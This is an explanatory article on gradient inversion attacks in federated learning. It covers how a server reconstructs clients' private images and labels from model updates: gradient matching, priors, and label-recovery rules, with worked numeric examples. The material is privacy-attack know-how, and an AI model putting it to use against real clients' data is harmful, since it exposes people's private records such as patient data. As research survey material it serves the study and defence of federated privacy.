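# Prior knowledge in gradient inversion attacks: labels, image smoothness, batch-normalisation statistics and generative models

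## How gradient inversion works and why it needs prior knowledge

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to a group of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model's weights, and sends back only that change. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round. Google's phone keyboard uses this method, as do projects in healthcare and finance.

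A gradient inversion attack tries to reconstruct a client's private data from the model update the client sends. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the pilot went no further. The regulator has since become more open to federated learning, provided the risk is properly assessed.

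In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the client runs all its chosen data through the model once, as a single batch, and sends the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error, or loss, changes as each weight changes. In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes EN/B training steps before sending its new weights, where N is the number of samples, B is the mini-batch size and E is the number of passes through the data. The server can recover only the sum of these steps, by subtracting the old weights from the new.

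Most attacks assume FedSGD because an exact gradient is easier to invert. Against FedAvg, the attacker has to simulate the client's local steps and match their combined update. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) did this for a client with one image and an untrained network, and 100 local steps did not degrade the reconstruction. But *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved that reconstruction becomes much harder as local steps accumulate. The settings differ in that a client with one image repeats nearly the same computation at each step, whereas a real client shuffles many images through many mini-batches.

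The usual attacker is the server itself, described in the literature as honest-but-curious. As Geiping and colleagues define it, this server may store and analyse each user's updates separately, but it may not change the model's architecture or send maliciously altered weights. A malicious server can recover data far more easily by inserting a layer that nearly copies the input into the gradient, but a client who inspects the model can notice this. The honest-but-curious server starts with the model, the gradient, the dimensions of the data and the number of samples. Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions by realism and place these at the most accessible level. Anything else the server knows or assumes about the data is a prior.

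### Gradient matching

The attack in its present form goes back to Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. An earlier attack had matched gradients as one component of a larger system, and Zhu and his co-authors showed that matching could do the work alone. The procedure is short:

1. Fill a dummy image with random noise and give it a random label.
2. Run it through the client's model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, exactly as the client did.
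3. Measure the distance between this dummy gradient and the client's gradient.
4. Compute how that distance would change if each pixel changed slightly, and move every pixel in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance stops falling.

The attack adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. Step 4 needs the derivative of a derivative, so the model has to be smooth. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and has a kink there, with the smooth sigmoid. They also removed strides, which make a filter skip positions, and attacked only networks with random, untrained weights. Under those conditions, the mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on four image datasets, for pixels scaled between 0 and 1, while an older method exceeded 0.2. The attack also recovered sentences from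 a language model almost word for word.

Batches were harder to reconstruct than single images. The gradient of a batch is an average over its images, so it does not depend on their order, and the optimiser can drift between the N! equally good orderings of N images. Updating one dummy image at a time restored convergence, though larger batches still took more iterations.

Later attacks add terms to the matching distance. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, give a general form with one such term; with several it reads

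$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y),\, g\big) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(x).$$

Here $g$ is the client's gradient, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y)$ is the gradient that the guess $x$ with label $y$ produces in a model with weights $\theta$, and $D$ is the distance between the two. Each $R_i$ is a regularisation term that penalises guesses that disagree with some prior, and $\lambda_i$ sets its strength. The 2019 attack had no such terms. According to Valadi and colleagues, the core of the objective has hardly changed since, and modern attacks differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker and what side information they add.

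### Judging a reconstruction

Researchers score a reconstruction against the original, which they have and a real attacker lacks. The commonest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. It takes the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels and converts it to decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. With pixels between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.001 gives 30 dB, so higher is closer. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a pretrained network and measures the distance between the features inside it, so lower is closer. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual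 Metric*, developed it with the help of 484,000 human judgements, because pixel-by-pixel measures miss much of what people notice. Blurring, for instance, changes a picture a great deal to the eye and very little in squared error.

These measures can conflict with one another and with human judgement. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) asked five annotators per image whether they could recognise what a gradient attack had reconstructed. They ranked 14 classifiers of small photographs by human recognition and by each measure, then compared the rankings. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. A model that looks safer by SSIM may therefore leak more that a person can recognise. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from a trained network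 looked better than those from an untrained one, even though their average PSNR was lower (13.95 dB against 19.83 dB). Small differences in PSNR are weak evidence, and large ones are most reliable when the images visibly differ in the same direction.

### Squared or cosine distance

The 2019 attack used the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues replaced it with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. They reasoned that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has gone, since a model that already fits an image produces a short gradient for it. The direction reflects how the model's predictions would change, which depends much more on what is in the image.

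They tested the choice on a trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using ten images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. The cosine version averaged 20.12 dB. Using the squared distance instead lowered the average to 15.13 dB, a much larger drop than removing their smoothness prior caused. The choice of optimiser mattered even more. Replacing Adam with L-BFGS, the older method used in the 2019 attack, lowered the average to 5.13 dB.

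The cosine distance is not always better. On the small, smooth, untrained network of the 2019 attack, the squared distance with L-BFGS reached 46.25 dB, close to a perfect copy, while the new cosine-based method reached only 18.00 dB. On a trained residual network, the older method reached 6.90 dB and the new one 13.95 dB. Real deployments seldom involve a network as easy to attack as the first.

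### Why matching is not enough

An attacker needs neither matching nor an image prior if the network's first layer is fully connected, so that each neuron computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from the whole input. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights $w$ is $c\,x$ and the gradient for the bias $b$ is $c$, where $c$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input exactly, as long as $c$ is not zero.

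*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extended the trick to batches. The attack finds a neuron that only one image in the batch activates, recovers that image by division, and subtracts its share from the gradient. This exposes further neurons that only one remaining image activates. A passive server recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, each with its correct label. This is a strong result because ImageNet photographs are much harder to rebuild than CIFAR-10 images. But image classifiers usually begin with convolutions rather than a fully connected layer, and the division fails on convolutions.

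A convolutional layer applies each small filter across the whole image, and the gradient for that filter sums the contributions from every position. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 weights over three colour channels has 1,728 weights, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. For each layer, Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, subtract the number of available equations from the number of unknown inputs. They count three sources of equations: one per weight gradient, one per known output of the layer, and some that carry over from earlier layers. If the result is positive, complete recovery is impossible. In their experiments, a network with a value of −484 gave a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, while two networks with a value of 405 gave errors of 0.056 and 0.063. Extra parameters in later layers did not help, because surplus equations there cannot make up for missing ones near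 the image.

Non-linear layers remove information too. A ReLU neuron whose output is zero contributes no equation for its input. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch and drops the rest.

Averaging over a batch makes reconstruction harder because the client sends one gradient of the same size however many images went into it. Eight CIFAR-10 images, for example, contain 24,576 unknown pixel values, compared with 3,072 for one image. Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values per image. Moving from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 images multiplies the relevant term by 7, and moving from one image to 64 multiplies it by 8. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which has a single minimum. Deep networks do not meet this assumption, so the bound is only a guide to scaling. Some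 images in a batch are easier to recover than others. From a batch of 100, Geiping and colleagues recovered a few recognisable pictures and many unrecognisable ones.

Valadi and colleagues distinguish two ways matching can fail. The objective may provide no signal towards the true image, or it may provide a signal that many different images fit equally well. In the second case, the attacker can use a prior to choose among those images. In the first, whatever the attacker recovers comes from the prior.

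Different images can produce the same gradient, even in a model with only two weights. For example, a single linear neuron with weights (1, 0) and no bias takes two pixels $(x_1, x_2)$ as input, with a target of 0 and half the squared error as the loss. The output is $x_1$, the loss is $x_1^2/2$, and the gradient with respect to the weights is $x_1 \cdot (x_1, x_2)$. A client with the input (0.2, 0.3) sends the gradient (0.04, 0.06), and so does a client with (−0.2, −0.3), because the minus signs cancel. No other input produces this gradient.

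An attack that minimises the squared distance can start from the guess (0.5, 0.1), which produces the gradient (0.25, 0.05), at a distance of 0.0442 from the client's. One correction with step size 0.5 moves the guess to (0.291, 0.105) and cuts the distance to 0.0029, and further steps lead to (0.2, 0.3). If the attack starts from (−0.5, −0.1) instead, every step is a mirror image, and it ends at (−0.2, −0.3), where the distance is also zero. The gradient gives no reason to prefer either answer, but the attacker can rule out the second because pixels are never negative.

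The cosine distance leaves more ambiguity. The input (0.4, 0.6) produces the gradient (0.16, 0.24), which points in the same direction as (0.04, 0.06), so every multiple of the true input matches perfectly. Ruling out negative pixels still leaves all the positive multiples. Adding a bias term to the neuron removes both ambiguities, because the gradient gains a third entry, 0.2, and dividing the other two entries by it gives the input.

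Larger networks have the same defect. Zhu and Blaschko found inputs that differ from the real data but produce identical gradients. They called these inputs twin data. A twin is a scaled-down copy of the original. When they started gradient matching near the twin, it converged to the twin, which helps explain why the 2019 attack depended so heavily on its random starting point.

### What a regularisation term means

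How much should an attacker trust the gradient, and how much the outside knowledge? Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, answer with Bayes' rule. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image before the attacker has the gradient, and let $p(g|x)$ be the probability that a client with image $x$ sends gradient $g$; it is spread out if the client adds noise for protection. Suppose the attacker succeeds by landing within some small distance of the original. The best guess is then the point whose neighbourhood holds the most probability given $g$, and as the permitted distance shrinks to zero this becomes

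$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\; p(g|x)\,p(x) = \arg\min_x\; \big[-\log p(g|x) - \log p(x)\big].$$

These two parts correspond to the two parts of the attack objective. If the client adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $-\log p(g|x)$ is the squared distance between the gradients divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Adding a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ is equivalent to assuming that an image's prior probability is proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. Multiplying the sum by $2\sigma^2$ and dropping the constant gives the squared distance plus $2\sigma^2\lambda R(x)$, so the prior should have more weight when the gradient is noisier. In the two-pixel example, the prior gives every image with a negative pixel a probability of zero, so the penalty on those images is infinite.

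On this reading, the 2019 attack assumes that all images are equally probable, which is false for photographs. Geiping and colleagues' attack assumes that smooth images are more probable.

Balunović and colleagues found that attacks work better when their assumptions are correct. On artificial data with a known Gaussian distribution and Laplacian noise on the gradient, the attack that assumed both correctly came closer to the original than attacks that got either one wrong. They then attacked CIFAR-10 images protected by a defence that set a random half of the gradient entries to zero and added Gaussian noise. On an untrained network, the attack with the matching $p(g|x)$ reached 20.73 dB, against 18.73 dB for the cosine distance and 16.60 dB for the squared distance, all with a smoothness prior. The attacker in these tests knew the exact form of the noise. Nobody can write down the true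 $p(x)$ for photographs, and the CIFAR-10 test needed an extra tuned weight to compensate for a crude approximation of it.

The Bayesian view also changes what counts as a leak. *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the distance between the attacker's beliefs about the data before and after seeing the client's update. By that definition, a sharp, plausible picture is not a leak if the attacker could have produced it without the gradient.

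Attackers have used four main kinds of prior:

- the labels of the images in the batch;
- the smoothness of natural images and the range of valid pixel values;
- the means and variances inside batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a network's features;
- a pretrained generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. An attacker who searches over latent vectors has far fewer unknowns to find, which is the reason that *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) gives for using one.

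Searching for the image and label together is difficult, so attacks usually work out the label from the gradient before changing any pixels, as in the general procedure that Guo and colleagues describe.

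## Recovering which labels are in the batch

A label is the class that an image belongs to, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". The attacker needs it because the gradient is computed from the loss, and a classifier's loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. The same photograph therefore produces different gradients under the labels "dog" and "cat". If the true label is "dog" and the attacker assumes "cat", the attacker is searching for an image that produces the observed gradient under the label "cat", and such an image may not exist. Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* that one wrong label in a batch was enough to make image reconstruction fail.

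The 2019 attack of Zhu and colleagues started from a random label and adjusted it along with the image. This adds one unknown per class for each image, as *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) points out, so eight ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible classes add 8,000 unknowns. The search often ended on the wrong class even for a single image. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) ran it 1,000 times on small untrained networks. It found the correct label in 89.9% of runs on MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes), 83.3% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) and 79.1% on LFW (photographs of 5,749 people's faces). According to Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) in *See through Gradients*, the joint search has difficulty converging on full-size ImageNet photographs.

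Labels can also be sensitive in themselves. Du and colleagues give the example of a user's purchase history. In the Swedish hospital pilot, the label was whether a patient returned to hospital.

### The sign rule for a single image

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the gradient of the network's last layer is enough to work out the label. By the time an image reaches that layer, the network has turned it into a list of numbers called features, written $h$. For each class $n$ the layer has a row of weights $w_n$ and usually a bias $b_n$, and it computes the logit, or raw score, $z_n = w_n \cdot h + b_n$. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

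$$p_n = \frac{e^{z_n}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class $t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

If $z_n$ rises slightly, the second term changes at the rate $p_n$. The first term changes at the rate −1 if $n$ is the true class and does not change otherwise. With $y_n$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the derivative is $p_n - y_n$. Since $z_n$ depends on the weights $w_n$ through $w_n \cdot h$, the chain rule gives

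$$\nabla_{w_n}\mathcal{L} = (p_n - y_n)\,h.$$

Every row of the last layer's gradient is therefore the same feature vector multiplied by a different number. That number is negative for the true class ($p_n - 1$) and positive for every other class ($p_n$), because $p_n$ lies between 0 and 1. Many networks apply ReLU or sigmoid just before the last layer, which makes the features non-negative, so only the true class's row has negative entries.

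Take a model with three classes and an image A that belongs to class 2. The model gives it the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and its features are (1, 0, 2). The multipliers are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, so the rows are

- class 1: (0.2, 0, 0.4)
- class 2: (−0.5, 0, −1.0)
- class 3: (0.3, 0, 0.6)

and only class 2 has negative entries.

The same numbers show the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the attacker has fixed the label at class 3. With the true image, row 2 of the attacker's gradient is (0.5, 0, 1.0) and row 3 is (−0.7, 0, −1.4). The squared distance from the client's rows is then 10. An image that activates no features makes every row zero, which gives a squared distance of only 1.90. The search therefore moves away from the true image and towards a blank one. It can never reach zero distance, because no image can give row 2 a negative entry when the label is fixed at class 3.

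Some networks have features that can be negative, which mixes the signs within each row, so Zhao and colleagues compare the rows instead. Since all the rows are multiples of the same vector, the dot product of two rows is negative only if one of them belongs to the true class. In the example, rows 1 and 2 give −0.5, rows 2 and 3 give −0.75, and rows 1 and 3 give 0.3, so row 2 belongs to the true class. This comparison fails with two classes because the two rows are always exact opposites, so the attacker has to know the sign of the features. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), which attacks language models that sort texts into two classes, uses the sign of each row's sum.

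With the rule, Zhao and colleagues recovered the correct label in every run on all three datasets. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture or on how long it has trained, but the rule occasionally fails in practice. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, tested it on single images with a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, and recovered the correct label for 95.6% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset. They traced the failures to images on which the model gives one class a probability of 1. If that class is wrong, the only two non-zero rows are opposites, so comparing rows cannot show which one belongs to the true label. If it is right, the gradient is zero, and the attacker can take the model's prediction as the label.

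### From one image to a batch

The sign rule needs the gradient of each image separately, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledged, but a client sends the average over its batch. Suppose the client's batch also contains an image B, which belongs to class 1. The model gives B the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and its features are (5, 1, 0). The multipliers for B are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the client sends the average of the two sets of rows:

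| Class | Row from A | Row from B | Average | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0, 0.4) | (−2.0, −0.4, 0) | (−0.9, −0.2, 0.2) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0, −1.0) | (1.5, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.15, −0.5) | 0.15 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.1, 0) | (0.4, 0.05, 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Extending the sign rule by adding up the entries of each row and looking for negative sums finds class 1 but misses class 2. Image A lowers the sum for class 2, but image B raises it by more because B has larger features, even though the model gives B only a 0.3 probability of being in class 2.

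Yin and colleagues take the smallest entry in each row instead. In the example the minima are −0.9, −0.5 and 0.05, so the rule correctly identifies classes 1 and 2. This works because A activates the third feature and B does not, so nothing from B can cancel A's negative entry in that column. Any row with a negative sum has a negative entry, so the minimum detects every class that the sum detects. It can also detect classes that the sum misses, because a row can have a negative entry without having a negative sum. A class absent from the batch never has a negative entry, because every image adds a non-negative amount to each entry in its row.

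The minimum rule can still miss a class. If A's features were (1, 0, 0), the average row for class 2 would be (0.5, 0.15, 0). Its minimum would be 0, the same as for class 3, so the attacker could not tell which of them was in the batch. Such misses become more likely as the batch grows, because more images activate each feature. In the full rule, the attacker sorts the classes by their minima and takes as many of the lowest as there are images in the batch, whether or not those minima are negative.

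Yin and colleagues tested both rules on 10,000 random ImageNet images, which they divided into batches without repeated labels. The accuracies below are for images from the training set:

| Batch size | Sum rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 95.89% | 99.56% |
| 32 | 89.88% | 99.29% |
| 64 | 84.51% | 98.79% |
| 96 | 80.53% | 97.88% |

On the validation set, whose images the network had not trained on, the minimum rule did about as well, with 99.47% at batch size 8 and 98.11% at 96.

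These figures count individual labels, but if one wrong label can spoil the images, the attacker needs every label in the batch to be right. At batch size 8, the minimum rule makes on average one mistake in every 28 batches, and the sum rule makes one in every three batches. At batch size 96, the minimum rule's 97.88% accuracy still leaves about two wrong labels per batch, compared with about 19 for the sum rule.

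Both rules depend on having many more classes than images. An untrained model with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001, so an image contributes about −0.999 times its features to the row for its own class and about 0.001 times its features to every other row. Yin and colleagues also observed that the negative contributions are usually far larger than the positive ones. With 10 classes the figures are −0.9 and 0.1, so if all the images have similar features, nine images from other classes are enough to cancel the negative contribution of one. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) still relies on this assumption. Its method treats most classes as if only one image in the batch affected them, on the grounds that batches are usually much smaller than the number of classes.

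If the last layer has a bias, the attacker can also use its gradient. For each image, the gradient for $b_n$ is $p_n - y_n$, which is not multiplied by the features, so images with large features have no extra influence. In the example the averages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and the two negative values identify both classes in the batch.

### Finding the classes with singular values

*Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to detect the classes that does not need non-negative features. For each image $n$, the multipliers $p_n - y_n$ form a list with one number per class, and only the number for the true class is negative. The last layer's gradient mixes these lists together, weighted by the features. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent components, recovers the set of all lists that can be made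 by adding and subtracting multiples of the originals, though not the originals themselves. The attacker then checks, for each class, whether that set contains a list that is negative for this class and positive for all the others. Every class in the batch passes, because an image of that class supplies such a list. The check is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

The method finds which classes are present but not how many images each one has, since a second image of a dog only adds another list of the same kind. It also needs the batch to be small relative to the number of features and the number of classes. The numbers in each list add up to zero, so with $C$ classes there are at most $C-1$ independent lists. Once the batch supplies that many, their combinations include every list that adds up to zero, and every class passes the test. This happens in the example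 with three classes and two images. Adding the lists for A and B, (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and reversing the signs gives (0.2, 0.2, −0.4), which would wrongly place class 3 in the batch. With 1,000 classes, the batch would have to supply 999 independent lists before every class passed.

### When the label rules hold

All of these methods need the gradient of the last layer, so they fail if a client does not share it. They also need cross-entropy loss. With a squared-error loss, the sign of the gradient does not identify the label, as *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* notes. The outputs are not confined between 0 and 1, so a wrong class can also have a negative derivative.

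The sum and minimum rules also need non-negative features. Dang and colleagues found that the minimum rule fails on EfficientNet, a common image classifier whose activation function can go slightly below zero. An absent class can then have negative gradient entries, so a negative minimum no longer shows that a class is in the batch.

The sign rule requires one-hot labels, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, but many training recipes soften them. Label smoothing moves a little of the weight to the other classes, and mixup blends two images and their labels. Suppose a smoothed label is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and the model predicts (0.025, 0.95, 0.025). The multipliers are −0.025, 0.05 and −0.025, so the true class has the only positive row and the sign rule picks the two wrong classes.

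Wang and colleagues developed a method for recovering smoothed and mixed labels from the gradients of single images. Since every row of the last layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the features $h$, any non-zero row gives the features up to one unknown scale. For each possible scale, the attacker runs the features through the last layer to get the probabilities, then subtracts the multipliers to get a candidate label. The entries of every candidate add up to 1, and a range of scales gives candidates with no negative entries, so the gradient alone does not determine the label. The attacker also needs a prior about the label, for example that a smoothed label has equal values everywhere except at the true class. With such priors, the method recovered at least 97.6% of the labels on three datasets with a ResNet-50.

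The most restrictive condition is that no two images in the batch share a label. Yin and colleagues state it openly and argue that it generally holds when the batch is much smaller than the number of classes. The birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday, shows how small the batch has to be. If each of $B$ images is equally likely to come from any of $C$ classes, the chance that all the labels differ is

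$$\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{C}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{B-1}{C}\right).$$

The chance of at least one repeat is 1 minus this:

| Batch size | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 2.8% |
| 16 | certain | 11.4% |
| 32 | certain | 39.4% |
| 64 | certain | 87.3% |
| 96 | certain | 99.1% |

With the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, a batch of four images has about a 50% chance of containing a repeated label. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the chance reaches 50% at 38 images. The 97.88% accuracy at batch size 96 therefore applies to batches with no repeated labels, which random sampling produces less than 1% of the time. Accuracy on real clients' batches is likely to be lower than in the table, because clients seldom hold every class in equal numbers, and any imbalance makes repeats more likely.

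A method that lists each class once misses repeated labels. A random ImageNet batch of 96 contains 91.6 different classes on average, so the method's average accuracy can be at most about 95%. A random CIFAR-10 batch of eight contains only 5.7 on average. The minimum rule also replaces each missing copy with a class that is not in the batch, because it always returns as many different classes as there are images. When Geng and colleagues tested it on batches of 16 in which one label appeared nine times, its accuracy was 49.39%, about what it would get by finding each class exactly once.

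Researchers often assume that the attacker already has the labels. Valadi and colleagues do so, saying that label recovery is typically straightforward if an update does not mix several examples of one class. That is reasonable for their tests on single images, where the sign rule applies. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes the rule as the first step in several attacks on a client's private image. For larger batches, *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) presents one of several methods that allow repeated labels. The peeling attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi instead tests every candidate label on each image it has recovered.

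## Counting repeated labels, and labels from trained models

A random batch of eight CIFAR-10 images has a 98% chance of containing a repeated label, so an attacker usually needs to know how many images each class has as well as which classes are present. The bias gradient of the last layer gives these counts exactly if the attacker knows the model's average prediction for the batch.

For one image, the bias gradient for class $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, the model's probability for the class minus the label. The client sends the average over its $B$ images. If $N_j$ of them belong to class $j$, the average of $y_j$ is $N_j/B$, so

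$$g_j = \bar{p}_j - \frac{N_j}{B}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N_j = B\,(\bar{p}_j - g_j),$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient that the server receives and $\bar{p}_j$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ over the batch. The server knows $B$ and $g_j$. It does not know $\bar{p}_j$, because that depends on the private images.

If the model is untrained, the server can guess $\bar{p}_j$, because the model gives every class roughly the same probability. With four classes, that is about 0.25 each. Suppose the batch has ten images and the gradients for the four classes are (−0.05, 0.25, −0.15, −0.05). The count for class 1 is 10 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 3, and the same calculation gives 0, 4 and 3 for the other classes. A rule based on signs would find the three classes present but not their counts. It would also miss any class with only one or two images, because its gradient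 would be positive (0.15 or 0.05).

An error in $\bar{p}_j$ causes an error $B$ times as large in the count. Rounding the count to a whole number corrects errors of less than half an image, so the estimate of $\bar{p}_j$ has to be within 0.05 of the true value for a batch of 10 and within about 0.002 for a batch of 256.

### Why training hides the counts

As a model learns, its predictions approach the labels. If every prediction were perfect, $\bar{p}_j$ would equal $N_j/B$ and the gradient would be zero for any mixture of classes. The formula would still hold, but the counts could be recovered only from $\bar{p}_j$, which the client does not send.

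Suppose instead that the model is partly trained and gives each of the ten images a probability of 0.94 for the correct class and 0.02 for each wrong one. The same batch now produces the gradients (−0.004, 0.02, −0.012, −0.004), which are the untrained model's gradients multiplied by 0.08. An attacker who still assumes $\bar{p}_j = 0.25$ gets counts of 2.54, 2.3, 2.62 and 2.54, which are almost equal. The differences between the classes keep the same proportions, but the attacker has to know how confident the model is to scale them back up.

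### Estimating the probabilities

Three methods published between 2021 and 2023 use some version of the formula and differ mainly in how they estimate the probabilities.

Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, work with the sum of each row of the last layer's weight gradient. Their attack, LLG (label leakage from gradients), treats this sum as

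$$G_j = m N_j + s_j.$$

The "impact" $m$ is the negative amount that one image adds to the row of its own class. The "offset" $s_j$ is the positive amount that comes from the model's predictions, so it contains the unknown $\bar{p}_j$. To estimate both, the attacker runs batches with known labels through a copy of the model. Batches containing only class $j$ give the impact, and batches of other classes give the offset for class $j$. The images can be real ones from the same classes, or black, white or random pixels.

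The attack then assigns labels one at a time. In the four-class example, if each image's features add up to 1, the impact is −0.1 and the offset is 0.25:

1. Each class with a negative sum must be present, so the attacker records classes 1, 3 and 4 once each and subtracts the impact from their sums. This leaves (0.05, 0.25, −0.05, 0.05).
2. Subtracting the offset from every class gives (−0.2, 0, −0.3, −0.2).
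3. The attacker records the class with the lowest sum, subtracts the impact from it, and repeats until there are ten labels. The result is again 3, 0, 4 and 3.

Wainakh and colleagues tested LLG on untrained networks, with batches of up to 128 images in which half shared one label and a quarter shared another. With real images from each class, the attack recovered more than 98% of the labels on four datasets. With dummy images, or with no estimate of the offset, accuracy ranged from about 75% to 100%. The MNIST tests took 54 seconds with LLG and 17.4 hours with the 2019 gradient-matching attack.

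Geng and colleagues use the counting formula almost unchanged. They feed dummy data through the network to estimate the average probabilities and the average feature total, and assume that every image in the batch has about the same feature total. On ImageNet batches of 4 to 256 images in which every label appeared twice, they recovered 94.2% to 100% of the labels. Dummy data work when the model's predictions hardly depend on the input, as in an untrained network, but a trained model's response to random pixels reveals little about its confidence on real photographs.

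Both methods add up the features, so they need an activation function that keeps the features non-negative. Otherwise positive and negative features can cancel, and the row sum no longer reflects the count. *Harmful Bias* presents an attack based on the bias gradient, which does not involve the features. This attack makes fewer assumptions than earlier attacks and applies to a wider range of networks.

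iLRG, the method of Ma, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning*, estimates the probabilities from the gradient itself. Dividing each row of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient, which is exact for a single image, gives an approximate set of features for each class in a batch. Running these through the last layer gives $p_{n,j}$, the probability that the model assigns to class $j$ when the image belongs to class $n$. The counts then satisfy one linear equation per class:

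$$g_j = \sum_n \frac{N_n}{B}\,p_{n,j} - \frac{N_j}{B}.$$

The method solves these equations with the pseudoinverse, a standard tool that gives the best fit when equations overlap or conflict slightly. It needs no extra data. Ma and colleagues recovered more than 96% of the counts in most of their tests, which covered three image datasets and four networks. The method still worked on a batch of 4,096 images and with features that can be negative. Other methods lose accuracy at much smaller batch sizes. The label step in *AFGI* (2024) recovered 98.9% of the labels in batches of 2 but only 79.2% in batches of 64.

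iLRG's weakness is its division step. In an untrained network, each class's row comes mostly from that class's own images. Once the model classifies those images well, they contribute almost nothing to the row. Misclassified images can then dominate it, and the division returns their features instead. This probably explains much of the accuracy loss that later tests found on trained models.

### RLU: labels from trained models and several local steps

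In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, Chen and Vikalo (2024) solve equations of the same kind but measure the model's confidence on real images. Their method, RLU, needs a small auxiliary dataset of labelled images from the same classes as the client's. The server also has to know the client's batch size, learning rate and number of local epochs, but not how many images of each class the client holds.

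The central quantity is $S_{n,j}$, which they call the erroneous confidence. It is the average probability that the model gives to a wrong class $j$ when the image belongs to class $n$. In an untrained model with $C$ classes it is about $1/C$, and it approaches 0 as the model improves. With one local epoch, the attack has four steps:

1. The server runs the auxiliary images through the current model and records the mean and covariance of the logits for each class.
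2. It assumes that the logits follow a normal distribution with these values, draws many simulated logits from it, and applies softmax to each. The averages give every $S_{n,j}$.
3. It divides the client's bias update by the learning rate, which gives $-g_j$ for plain gradient descent, and writes one equation per class:

$$-g_j = \frac{N_j}{B}\sum_{n\neq j} S_{j,n} - \sum_{n\neq j}\frac{N_n}{B}\,S_{n,j}.$$

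4. It finds the shares $N_j/B$ that minimise the squared error in these equations, subject to every share lying between 0 and 1 and all of them adding up to 1. Multiplying by $B$ and rounding gives the counts.

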